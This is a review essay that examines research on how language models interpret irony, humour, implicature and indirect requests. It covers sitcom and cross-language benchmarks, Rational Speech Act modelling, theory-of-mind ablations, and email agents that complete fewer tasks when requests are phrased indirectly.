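Averaged over the three phenomena, every model did worse on the sitcom questions in both languages. In English, Gemini's score fell by 11.9 points, and the average for the eight models fell by 15.5. On humour alone, Gemini's score fell slightly more than the average, partly because weak models were already scoring near chance and could not fall much further.

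Twenty questions are too few to measure any single drop precisely. Gemini's loss on irony is less than half a question, and DeepSeek improved. Gemini's 78.3% on sitcom humour has a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 57% to 91%. The evidence for an overall drop is stronger. In Cao and colleagues' statistical analysis, moving from constructed to sitcom questions roughly halved the odds of a correct answer (p < 0.001).

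### Are the sitcom questions just harder?

Ten native speakers of each language, all students, answered the 60 sitcom questions in that language. Gemini beat the students on all three phenomena in English. In Chinese it beat them on humour (85% against 66.5%) and irony (95% against 90%), but fell one point short on maxims (90% against 91%).

Cao and colleagues argue that difficulty alone can't explain the drop, because most models scored below people. But those models may have been just as far below people on the constructed questions. We would need human scores on both sets to know, and the students answered only the sitcom questions.

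The jokes look especially doubtful as test items. In one, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, Daniel tells him to look on the bright side, and Jake asks what the bright side is. The answer scored as correct is the line from the script, "Only nine more months to Comic-Con," so a reader who prefers "At least you two never moved in together" gets the question wrong. Viewers of the series know that its characters love comics, but the researchers shortened the scenes and changed the names so that models wouldn't recognise them, which also hides who is speaking.

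The wrong answers to the irony questions seem to be more tempting in the sitcom set than in the constructed one. In one question, someone asks Ben whether he has considered a massage for his stiff neck, and he replies that he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing him with oil. The options include the literal reading, that he is keen on the idea, and an associative one, that massage therapy is an underrated profession. On the constructed English irony questions, 94% of the models' errors were literal and 6% associative. On the sitcom questions, the figures were 54% and 42%. People chose the associative option in 52% of their errors, so the new distractors probably mislead people as well as models.

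Contamination could also widen the gap, since a model that has seen the older constructed questions will lose that advantage on new ones.

Pooling all the models, Cao and colleagues found that literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. In English, the difference was small for irony and maxims, and the human figures are based on only 29 and 42 errors. The difference was much clearer for Chinese irony, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 3 of the 20 made by people. But weak models made most of the pooled errors. Averaged over the three phenomena, Gemini's share of literal errors was 47% in English and 17% in Chinese, close to the human shares of 42% and 15%.

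### Prompts about the speaker's mind

The researchers also tried two prompts that made a model write out its reasoning before it saw the question again and chose an answer. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in the Chain-of-Thought prompt and for what the speaker thought, felt or intended in the Theory-of-Mind prompt. The table shows average accuracy on the sitcom questions.

| | Answer only | Chain-of-Thought | Theory-of-Mind |
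|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.6% | 48.3% | 52.9% |
| Chinese | 47.9% | 49.4% | 53.8% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped more with the short yes/no items, adding 5.7 points in English and 3.4 in Chinese. It slightly increased the share of errors that were literal interpretations, while the Theory-of-Mind prompt slightly reduced it. Neither prompt helped Gemini, whose average over the whole English test fell from 93.5% to 91.8% with the Theory-of-Mind prompt. Llama 3.3's average rose from 66.8% to 70.6% with the same prompt.

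The most successful wording of the Theory-of-Mind prompt included an instruction to look beyond the literal meaning. This instruction is useful on a test where the irony questions contain no sincere remarks, but it might do harm elsewhere. The models' built-in thinking was off or minimal, so the results don't show how well Gemini or DeepSeek would normally interpret these scenes.

### An earlier test from the same sitcom

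Older results from *My Own Swordsman* suggest that sitcom dialogue need not be hard for a strong model. Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) took 200 dialogues from the series for *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*. The dialogues average almost seven turns each. The researchers added background information in brackets where a reader would need it and left out implicatures that depended on slang. In one dialogue, Wei complains that she finally *sneaked out* of her parents' house. When someone remarks on the phrase, she claims she meant *skated* out, since the capital is covered in ice. The two verbs share a Chinese character, and the correct answer is that she is covering up a slip of the tongue.

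GPT-4 chose the right interpretation in 94% of the dialogues, and ten native speakers averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32. The best open model, CausalLM with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.5%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 24%, about chance, although it had scored above 60% on the English questions of Hu and colleagues. The two tests differ in both language and type of dialogue, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

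Yue and colleagues then had five models explain the implicatures in 32 dialogues in their own words, and 15 linguistics students rated the explanations. GPT-4 averaged 4.24 for reasonableness (apparently out of 5), GPT-3.5-Turbo 3.17 and CausalLM 2.33. CausalLM had beaten GPT-3.5-Turbo by more than 23 points when choosing from four options. Part of this reversal may come from the multiple-choice scoring, which used CausalLM's probabilities for the four letters but GPT-3.5-Turbo's written answers. CausalLM also repeatedly switched to English, which may have lowered its ratings. Still, a high multiple-choice score evidently didn't guarantee a sensible explanation.

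### Comments that nobody scripted

Unlike sitcom writers, who want an audience to get the point at once, people who post online often write for insiders. For *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected indirect and playful comments from four Chinese platforms. They kept comments that depended on earlier posts, had a recoverable meaning and were easy to misread. Eight language models wrote questions about the likely misreadings, and human annotators approved or repaired 4,735 of the questions.

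Each model was scored on questions written by other models. The average score was 68.7% and the best was 81.4%, compared with 90.8% for people on a sample of 300. When models answered incorrectly, they often identified a comment as ironic but mistook its target or the writer's purpose. A multiple-choice question that only asks whether a remark is ironic would miss these errors.

The gap between people and models is larger than Gemini's results on sitcoms suggest, but it doesn't measure how often models misread ordinary comments, because the researchers looked for difficult ones. Oddly, a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters scored highest of the models, above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so something other than pragmatic skill may have affected the results.

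### The same questions in Chinese

Only the constructed questions can show the effect of language, because each Chinese question matches an English one, while the English and Chinese sitcom questions come from different series. Three language models each adapted every English question into Chinese, and annotators picked the best version of each and revised it. The table shows average accuracy over all seven phenomena.

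| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 78.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 57.4% | 37.8% |

Cao and colleagues describe this as a difference between models developed mainly in English and models developed mainly in Chinese. Over the whole test, their English group scored 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese, while their Chinese group scored 67.4% and 70.7%. But the English group is made up of Gemini and three Llama models, and Gemini's overall score was only 0.6 points lower in Chinese, so nearly all of the group's drop comes from Llama. A plausible cause is that only about 8% of the Llama 3 training data was multilingual. The Chinese questions are unlikely to be harder, because DeepSeek and all three Qwen models did slightly better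 on them than on the English ones.

### How translation changes a question

A literal translation can lose the clue readers need to infer what a speaker means. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) created two Slovene tests and found that many questions that rely on such clues needed more than translation. In one English question, Mark asks his mother about his new girlfriend, and she replies, "This young lady is 100% polyester." An English reader can work out the insult because polyester is an artificial fabric. In the Slovene version, the mother's reply literally means that the girlfriend is "playing blind mice", a set phrase for not being quite sincere.

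The Slovene sentence is natural, but understanding it takes a different skill. The English reader has to work out what a person and a fabric could have in common. A Slovene reader who knows the phrase can simply recall its meaning, and one who doesn't has little to reason from. A wrong answer in Slovene may therefore reflect a gap in vocabulary rather than a failure of inference. But keeping "polyester" in the translation could produce a comparison that Slovene readers don't find meaningful.

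Errors can also build up over several translations. The larger Slovene test, with 300 questions about Grice's maxims, was translated from an English version of a Korean test. In some of the English questions, the earlier translators had adapted the remark but not the answer options, so Brglez and Vintar had to consult other language versions to work out what the speaker meant.

They then gave the questions to Slovene speakers, at least six per question. The table compares people with GPT-5 on the 240 test questions.

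| Type of remark | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flouts quality | 92% | 92% |
| Flouts quantity | 81% | 66% |
| Flouts relation | 89% | 85% |
| Flouts manner | 67% | 67% |
| Literal | 95% | 97% |
| All | 85% | 81% |

People found the manner questions as hard as GPT-5 did, so its 67% on them isn't evidence of a weakness in Slovene. Its results on the literal remarks show that it wasn't finding hidden meanings everywhere. The only clear gap between GPT-5 and people is on quantity, but that result is based on about 48 questions, and a chat version of GPT-5 scored 76%.

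GPT-5 scored 99% on the other Slovene test, which adapts questions about irony, metaphor and humour. This score may overstate its ability in Slovene, because many questions stay close to English originals that it could have seen in training, and it might reach the answer through English.

### Questions written by native speakers

Writing new questions in each language avoids those problems but makes languages harder to compare. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contains 578 items written by four native speakers in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, including multiple-choice questions, inference pairs and sentences to translate into English. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had the best multiple-choice score of the five models at 86%. Sarvam, which is more than three times as large and had dedicated training on Indian languages, scored 77%. When models answered wrongly,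 they chose the literal option 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if errors were random.

Some of these questions test knowledge of fixed expressions. In one, a Tamil mother tells departing guests, in effect, "wet your hands and go", a traditional way of inviting them to stay and eat. All five models got this wrong, though three answered that she was telling the guests to go home and eat, so they had at least connected wet hands with food. In another question, a Punjabi speaker says he will "bathe in the Ganga" once his daughter is married, meaning that he will be relieved to have fulfilled a duty.

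Other failures are harder to attribute to idioms. In one item, someone arrives late and an aunt announces in Punjabi that the VIP is here and the programme can start. An English speaker can recognise the sarcasm in translation, but all five models took the remark as a sincere welcome. Singh and colleagues didn't test English versions of their items, so the models may have misunderstood the Punjabi or may be poor at sarcasm in any language.

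Multiple-choice accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.5% when the researchers switched from Latin letters, which many people use to type these languages, to the native scripts. Changing the script doesn't change the implied meaning, so the difference in accuracy isn't a failure of inference.

Scores on the inference pairs were much lower, at 43% for Gemma, but some of the expected answers are questionable. In one item, a Punjabi aunt tells a younger relative that she looks thin, and the model must judge the claim that the aunt was mocking her. The expected answer is "false", since such remarks normally express concern. Four of the five models answered "undetermined", which is reasonable if "false" requires proof. The study reports no human accuracy, so it is unclear how many native speakers would agree with the answer key. Many of its results for a particular phenomenon in a particular language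 are also based on only about nine questions.

### Separating dialogue, language and difficulty

Llama's lower scores in Chinese are the clearest effect of language, because the questions match across languages and other models didn't do worse on the Chinese versions. No study isolates the effect of dialogue like this. Dialogue may well explain part of the drop on sitcom questions, since a reader has to follow several turns, but those questions also had new distractors and scriptwriters' jokes, and models were less likely to have seen them in training. A researcher could retell each scene as a short story, keep the remark and the answer options, and give both versions to people and models. If only models did worse, and only on the dialogue version, that would show a weakness in following conversation.

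Idioms need a different check, in which a tester asks the model what Tamil speakers normally mean by "wet your hands and go" before using the phrase in a story. If the model explains the phrase correctly but misreads the mother in the story, it has failed at inference. If it can't explain the phrase, it may only need to learn it.

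## Do models infer intentions or recognise familiar phrasings?

The *inference hypothesis* is that a model that correctly calls "Can you pass the salt?" a request combines the words with the context to estimate what the speaker intends. The *recognition hypothesis* is that the model has only learned which meanings usually go with which phrases, since this sentence may appear as a request thousands of times in its training data. Both hypotheses predict high scores on familiar phrases in their usual settings.

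The hypotheses make different predictions when the context changes but the wording doesn't. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father asks his daughter while she is playing a video game. When a panicked student asks classmates, it suggests that the student hasn't finished. A model that infers intentions should interpret the question differently in each scene, while one that only recognises the phrase should give the same answer in both. Earlier results are mixed. The models Hu and colleagues tested did much worse on irony without the stories, so they had been using the context. But most of the models Kou and colleagues tested took "some" to mean "not all" about equally often whether or not the speaker had checked every case.

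A model that correctly changes its answer when the context changes may still be relying on recognition, because whole scenes can be familiar too. Many stories, for example, include a father scolding a child who is gaming. Varying the context can therefore rule out that models attach one meaning to each phrase, but they may still attach meanings to familiar combinations of phrase and situation.

### Inference as a calculation

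The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model makes the inference hypothesis precise. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes its three layers. A *literal listener* believes the literal meaning of the words. A *speaker* chooses words by predicting their effect on the literal listener. A *pragmatic listener* reasons backwards from the words to what the speaker probably had in mind.

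literal listener: L₀(state | words) ∝ P(state) × truth(words, state)

speaker: S₁(words | state) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(state | words) − cost(words)])

pragmatic listener: L₁(state | words) ∝ P(state) × S₁(words | state)

A state is a way the world might be, and P(state), its prior probability, is how likely the listener thought it was before hearing anything. Truth is 1 if the words are true in that state and 0 if they aren't. Cost is the effort of saying the words. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide the results by their total to get probabilities. α measures the speaker's rationality, meaning how consistently the speaker chooses the most effective words.

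Suppose a teacher who knows the exam results says "Some students passed." Either all the students passed or some but not all did, and the listener starts out thinking these two possibilities equally likely. The teacher could have said "some" or "all" with equal ease.

1. "Some" is true in both states, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5. "All" is true in only one state, so it leaves the literal listener certain.
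2. If not all the students passed, a truthful teacher must say "some". If they all passed, "some" gets a weight of 0.5 to the power α and "all" gets a weight of 1.
3. The pragmatic listener compares how likely the teacher was to say "some" in each state.

| | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher says "some" when not all passed | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher says "some" when all passed | 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 | 0.0625 / 1.0625 = 0.06 |
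| Pragmatic listener's probability of "not all" | 1 / 1.33 = 0.75 | 1 / 1.06 = 0.94 |

The literal listener would have stopped at 0.5. The rest of the increase comes from the inference that a teacher whose students had all passed would probably have said so. This is Grice's argument from the maxim of quantity in numerical form.

The same words can lead to a different conclusion if the listener has different expectations. If nearly every class passes in full, the pragmatic listener might start with a probability of 0.9 for "all". With α at 1, hearing "some" raises the probability of "not all" from 0.10 to 0.25, so the listener has drawn the implicature but still thinks it is probably false. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) cites the linguist Craige Roberts, who argued that the question under discussion determines whether "some" conveys "not all". If someone has asked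 whether any students passed, "Some did" answers the question and need not suggest anything about the rest.

Scontras and colleagues show that, with equal priors, the speaker's formula splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. The basic model has no factor for relevance, though extended versions add the question under discussion. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) argues that the model's foundation, the literal listener, has no clear place in Grice's account, where the hearer asks why a cooperative speaker would say what they said. This objection matters more if the model's layers are meant as steps in a listener's thinking than if the model only specifies what a rational listener should conclude.

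### Letting language models supply the alternatives

The calculation above works because the teacher could only have said one of two things. Nobody can list everything that a person might have said instead of "I wore gloves", or everything that sentence might mean. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, address this with SAGE, a framework in which a language model proposes the alternatives and judges them, while an ordinary program controls the order of the steps. None of the three systems they built this way is an RSA model, but all of them reason about alternatives in stages that a researcher can inspect.

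One of the systems follows Grice's account of implicature. Suppose you ask Betsy how Alex performed at a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song."

1. A language model checks the reply against assumptions based on Grice's maxims and flags those that it seems to violate.
2. The program picks the most plausible violation by comparing probabilities. Here it might be that Betsy gave too little information.
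3. A language model proposes four interpretations that would explain the violation.
4. A language model matches each interpretation to one of the test's answer options, and the program chooses the option with the most matches. The expected answer is that the performance was dull.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this system with asking the same language model directly. They measured each method's accuracy and the probability it assigned to human participants' choices, including those of 285 people who answered a new set of questions. Averaged over three underlying language models, the staged system did better on both measures, but the improvement came from GPT-3.5-turbo and a small Llama model. With GPT-4o, the two methods fitted the human data about equally well.

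The maxims contributed little. A version that proposed interpretations without first considering the maxims was only slightly less accurate, and still more accurate than asking the question directly. GPT-3.5-turbo also flagged almost every maxim as violated, far more than people did. But people rated the proposed interpretations about as natural as ones the researchers had written. The researchers cautiously suggest that a listener may need a good supply of possible interpretations more than a check of each maxim.

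Another of their systems handles sentences such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests something less direct than "Black Bart killed the sheriff". When asked directly, GPT-3.5-turbo almost always chose the ordinary kind of event for both types of sentence. The staged system used the same model to suggest simpler wordings and judge which event was more typical. This system chose the expected reading about 80% of the time for each type. GPT-3.5-turbo could evidently make the judgements the inference required, but did not combine them when asked directly. The 80% figure may be optimistic, because the researchers tuned the prompts while developing the system.

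### One question in many contexts

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, tested the prediction about changing contexts with 300 everyday questions. In one item, a timid house guest asks "Don't you feel cold?" of a host sitting beside an open, draughty window. The model chooses among five interpretations:

- Please close the window. (correct)
- You should put on a jacket.
- I'm offering to turn on the heater.
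- That was a cruel thing to do.
- I would like to know whether you feel cold.

Each wrong answer is a sensible interpretation of the same question in some other context, so the wording doesn't show which answer is right. GPT-4o wrote the contexts and interpretations. Arai and Ren then kept 819 items on which at least four of five people chose the same answer, and selected 400 difficult ones for their main comparison.

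On the difficult items, people averaged 88%, and guessing would give 20%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models, with 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5 and GPT-4o 62%, and GPT-5-nano 45%. (The paper's introduction gives 76% for GPT-4o, which doesn't match its results table.) The selection exaggerates the gap between people and models, because the researchers chose items partly for low agreement between the two. They also required four of five people to agree, which makes a low human score almost impossible. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

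These scores are hard to explain if models attach one fixed meaning to each question. But a model may be able to choose the right answer from the context alone, since an open window and a cold draught suggest "Please close the window" whatever the guest says. Removing the question from each item would show how often the context is enough.

The typical errors also fit badly with the idea that models ignore context. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People interpreted this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another item, a parent who has ignored a child's request for louder music "sheepishly" asks for the volume to be turned down. People interpreted this as a request, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the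 child's love of music. In both cases, the model gave too much weight to one detail.

Arai and Ren tried to correct this by prompting models to be generous about the speaker's intent and not to assume malice without support from the context. They also tested a prompt with a warning against conclusions based on irrelevant details, and one that guided models to consider what the question means without its context and then how the context changes it. The charitable prompt helped the smaller GPT models about as much as the warning did, but less than the guided reasoning. It made little or no difference to the larger models. Across the prompts tested, GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the full set rose from 41% to as much as 73%, and GPT-5-mini's from 71% to 81%. If the larger models were simply too suspicious, the charitable prompt should have helped them more.

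### When mentioning something makes it seem unusual

In *Hey, guess what* (2026), Chi, Choi and colleagues keep a phrase fixed and change the event it introduces. Suppose someone says of a friend, "Anahita thanked her boss. And hey, guess what, she meant it!" People usually mean their thanks, so the listener infers that Anahita usually doesn't, because otherwise the second sentence would be pointless. If the speaker had said "And hey, guess what, she was in tears!", the news would be surprising enough to need no such explanation, and a listener might conclude only that Anahita cries more often than expected.

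The researchers asked 575 people to rate how likely such events were in general for the person described. Some read a dialogue that didn't mention the event, some read a plain mention, and some read a mention introduced by "And hey, guess what". With the introduction, people rated ordinary events as less typical for that person and unusual events as more typical. With a plain mention, they rated both kinds as more typical. They also inferred more strongly that an event was atypical when this reflected badly on the person, as it does on Anahita.

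Only six of 28 combinations of model and testing method showed statistically significant shifts in both directions after "And hey, guess what". Four of these used larger models that wrote out their reasoning first. A model that had learned only that this phrase introduces something unusual would not be expected to rate Anahita as *more* likely to cry. However, if the phrase made a model's ratings less certain, high ratings would also fall and low ratings rise. Comparing the ratings after the phrase with those after the plain mention would help to rule this out, as it does for people.

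A model that can infer intentions may still fail this test, because the inference depends on knowing what is typical. In a separate experiment, Chi and colleagues asked 330 people how likely the events were for people in general. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning agreed with the human answers at a Cohen's κ above 0.4 for both ordinary and unusual events. Most models also changed many of their ratings when the researchers put the same event into a short dialogue with names, even though the dialogue gave no new information about the event. Models that agreed more with people about typicality tended to draw more of the inferences.

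### Do pragmatics and theory of mind share parts of a model?

If models infer what speakers mean by reasoning about what they believe and want, the parts of a model that support theory of mind should also support pragmatics. *On Emergent Social World Models* tested this by disabling some of those parts in 20 open models. The researchers adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find regions of the brain:

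1. They had GPT-5 write short stories modelled on those used in brain-imaging studies. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, so the reader must work out where Tom will look. A matching control story has an outdated bus timetable instead of a person with an outdated belief.
2. They recorded the activity of each *unit*, which is a single number in the output of one of the model's layers, just before the model answered.
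3. They selected the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total.
4. They set those units to zero and retested the model. For comparison, they also disabled an equal number of units that had responded least to the difference.

Disabling the selected units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than disabling the comparison units did. This supports some sharing of units between the two abilities, but the difference was small. For pragmatics, the estimated drop was 0.30 on the scale of the statistical analysis, only 0.07 more than the drop from disabling the comparison units, so most of the drop was not specific to the selected units. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual for this kind of analysis, a model with 60% accuracy would fall to about 53% after losing the selected units and to about 54% after losing the comparison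 units.

The shared units may not be specific to reasoning about minds either. Disabling them didn't clearly lower scores on general language tests, but the researchers also couldn't show that it harmed pragmatics more than general language. Disabling the units found with two of the story sets affected *entity tracking*, the ability to follow where objects are and what happens to them, about as much as it affected the social tasks. Social tasks can require this ability too, since a model needs to follow where the keys are to answer the question about Tom. The units found with stories about what speakers intend to communicate should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, but disabling them didn't have the predicted effect.

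The same study found a correlation of 0.68 between the two kinds of test score, so each accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. General reasoning ability could explain much of that link, since the main behavioural analysis didn't control for it.

### Judging an answer and producing one

A model that understands what makes an answer appropriate might be expected to produce such answers as well as recognise them. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models on both, using the same underlying items from three tasks: rejecting false presuppositions, choosing words with the right presupposition (such as "the sun" instead of "a sun"), and completing logical deductions. Only three models did the false-presupposition task, for which the researchers reused answers from earlier studies.

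Many models were better judges than producers. Mistral-7B rejected hardly any of the false presuppositions in questions about German politics, but it correctly classified over 30% of answers to those questions as accepting the presupposition, rejecting it or being unclear. On the word-choice task, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters scored 56 percentage points higher as a judge than as a producer. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had perfect scores as producers on that task but scored 14 and 18 points lower as judges.

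Judging and producing differ in more than the direction of communication. When the models judged false presuppositions, the false assumption was stated explicitly, so they didn't have to find it. In the word-choice task, producers chose between two words given in the prompt, while judges saw one sentence and had to decide whether it was appropriate. This may explain why GPT-5 and Claude did better as producers. Formatting caused some of the other differences. On the deductions, the researchers could interpret only 5% of Claude's judgements, so its 5% accuracy as a judge isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

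Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether a model that judged an item correctly had produced a correct answer to it. On one set of false presuppositions, GPT-4o had answered correctly in 97.1% of the cases it judged correctly and in 3.0% of those it misjudged. If GPT-4o was judging its own earlier answers, as the pairing suggests, it could produce this pattern without a close link between the two abilities, by calling nearly every answer a rejection. It would then be right whenever the answer was a rejection and wrong otherwise. On word choice, GPT-4o produced the right word less often for items it judged correctly (64.4%) than for items it misjudged (100%).

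### What a dissociation can prove

A *dissociation* is a result in which a system does well on one task and badly on another that seems to need the same ability. It shows that success on the first task doesn't guarantee success on the second, so a high score as a judge can't replace a test of what a model writes. It doesn't show which ability is missing. The poorer result may come from a lack of inference, but also from the format, missing knowledge or the extra work of composing an answer.

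A dissociation also doesn't show that a model only recognises phrases, because people have dissociations too. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study of more than 100,000 children in which understanding typically came before speaking and exceeded it. A child who can't yet say a word may still understand it. Sieker and Zarrieß don't test implicature in their own study, and they make no claims about the mechanisms inside the models.

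Defenders of the models also reply that people rely on conventional phrasings too. On Morgan's account, custom lets listeners understand "Can you pass the salt?" as a request without working through Searle's ten steps of inference. *On Emergent Social World Models* likewise allows that people may sometimes use heuristics that take less effort than reasoning explicitly about other minds. Recognising familiar phrasings is therefore part of ordinary competence, and doing so doesn't set a model apart from people.

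The reply works for "Can you pass the salt?" but is weaker when the usual interpretation is wrong. People who take "It's cold in here" as a hint to turn on the heater can abandon that interpretation when they learn that the speaker knows the heater is broken. To match them, a model needs to notice when a familiar phrase doesn't have its usual meaning and work out what the speaker meant instead.

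## What happens when an agent is given its task indirectly?

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as programs that search an inbox or delete an email. Current agents complete fewer tasks when users word their requests indirectly, mostly because the agents leave out part of the work. In the clearest case, one agent's success rate fell from 52% to 30%. Indirectness may not be the only cause, because the rewording also made some requests vaguer.

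### How people phrase requests to ChatGPT

*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Nearly all the prompts asked for something. The table shows the forms these requests took (a few fit two forms).

| Form | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
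| Direct: command | "Translate the song." | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Direct: question seeking information | "Who wrote this song?" | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Indirect: statement | "I need this song translated." | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Indirect: question requesting a task | "Can you translate this song?" | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Indirect: fragment | "translate song" | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Indirect: pasted material only | the song's lyrics | 3.9% | 7.6% |

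They also recorded whether each request for a task named the action. "Translate the text below" does, while "Here's the song" leaves the model to infer it. The share of requests that named the action fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. Part of this drop comes from follow-up messages such as "Do the same for the rest", which depend on earlier turns. Among first messages alone, the share fell from 67.6% to 55.4%.

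Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to trust the system to infer what they want. But ChatGPT also gained many new users in those two years, who may write differently, and people may prefer to share conversations that went well. Claude Opus 4.7 did the first round of labelling, and the researchers corrected its labels without measuring how well they agreed with each other. Their "indirect" category is much broader than hints like "The air feels stuffy", so the study shows that users left more unsaid, but not that they hinted more.

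### The same task in different words

*Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2024) claims that large language models handle hints such as "It's cold in here" well, while the smaller models in virtual assistants often struggle. Newer results suggest that large models have trouble too, at least when they have to carry out the task.

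Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, tested this by rewording requests to email assistants while trying to keep the task the same. An invented pair illustrates the idea:

- Direct: "Delete Priya's last email about the budget."
- Indirect: "I don't need Priya's last email about the budget any more."

A language model, gpt-5.4-mini, rewrote each request in ten styles. For the indirect style, it could use twelve strategies, such as giving a reason for needing the answer or saying that someone else had asked. Both real hints and forms like "Do you happen to know...?" counted as indirect, so the results don't show which level of indirectness hurts performance. A separate program imitated four varieties of English.

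The researchers then checked the rewrites:

1. A program rejected any that had lost a number or another protected detail, such as an email address.
2. A language model judged whether the rewrite still asked for exactly the same thing.
3. A language model judged whether it had the intended style and, for most of the marked styles, whether a person might plausibly have typed it.

Two of the researchers also labelled 120 rewrites themselves, including 20 indirect ones, and agreed on every judgement about intent.

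They used three benchmarks:

- EnronQA has 400 questions about emails. A search program picks five emails from the user's inbox, and the model answers from them.
- ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which an agent must make the right tool calls. One missing or incorrect action fails the whole conversation.
- WorkBench has 90 email tasks. The agent succeeds only if the simulated office ends up in exactly the right state.

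The table shows how gpt-5.6-terra did with the original wording and how many percentage points it gained or lost with each rewrite. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (success rate) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
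| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |

Indirect wording was the only style that significantly lowered performance on all three benchmarks. The direct rewrites made little difference, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the losses. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so a few of the smaller effects may be due to chance. But indirect wording also had larger effects, lowering ToolTalk scores by 19.7 points for gpt-5.4-mini and 14.3 points for Kimi-K2.6.

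ToolTalk's scoring magnifies the loss because the agent has to get every user turn in a conversation right, and conversations average about four. If turns were equally hard and independent, a drop in per-turn accuracy from 85% to 74% would be enough to cut the success rate from 52% to 30%.

### Work left undone

On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that gpt-5.6-terra made fell by 11.3 percentage points when requests were worded indirectly. Its rate of incorrect actions rose by 3.0 points, which could be chance (p = 0.14). The two other models also made significantly fewer required calls, without a significant rise in incorrect actions.

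Results on WorkBench were similar. With indirect wording, gpt-5.6-terra nearly always used some tool and made no more unwanted changes than before, so the additional failures were probably tasks in which it looked something up but never made the requested change. With formal wording, the share of tasks in which it made no tool calls rose from 0.4% to 12.2%.

An agent can have good reason to leave out an action. For example, an agent that reads "I don't need Priya's last email about the budget any more" might ask whether to delete or archive it. The benchmarks would score that question as a missing action, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often agents asked such questions. Their results therefore can't distinguish agents that missed the request from agents that recognised it as likely and asked for confirmation.

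### Finding the email and reading the request

On EnronQA, an assistant can fail because the search program doesn't find the right email or because the model gives a wrong answer even with that email. Verbose wording mostly caused search failures. With BM25, a search program that matches words, the right email dropped out of the top five for an additional 28.0% of questions, and accuracy fell by 26.0 points. With SPLADE, a trained search program that the researchers used for their main results, verbose wording hardly affected the search, and accuracy fell by only 3.0 points.

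Chen and colleagues conclude that indirect wording causes the second problem, because accuracy fell by more than the search success rate did. But the differences are small. With SPLADE, the model answered 13 fewer of the 400 questions correctly, and the search found the right email for 7 fewer, so failed searches could explain about half of the loss.

To look for misreading more directly, the researchers examined questions that the model had answered correctly in the original wording but got wrong after a rewrite, even though the search had found the email. They found 44 such errors across the ten styles. In four, the model gave the wrong kind of answer, such as a name when the question asked for a time, and in two it claimed that the answer wasn't there. These six suggest that it misread the question. Another 19 answers contained claims that the email didn't support, which could have causes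 other than misreading, and nine errors were due to faulty reference answers or overly strict grading.

### Is indirectness the cause?

Some of the rewriting strategies changed more than how direct the request was. One told the rewriting model to "be tentative and under-specify". Another had the user remark that the email left the point open, which is false whenever the email contains the answer. People might also do worse with requests like these, but the study didn't test people.

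The published WorkBench result covers all 90 tasks, but only 64 of the indirect rewrites passed the checks. The other 26 failed mainly because hiding the action often also removed the detail that identified which record to change. The paper doesn't explain what the agent received for those 26 tasks. If it received the rejected rewrites, those alone could account for the loss of about ten tasks. If it received the original wording, indirectness lowered performance by about 15 points on the 64 reworded tasks, more than the published result suggests.

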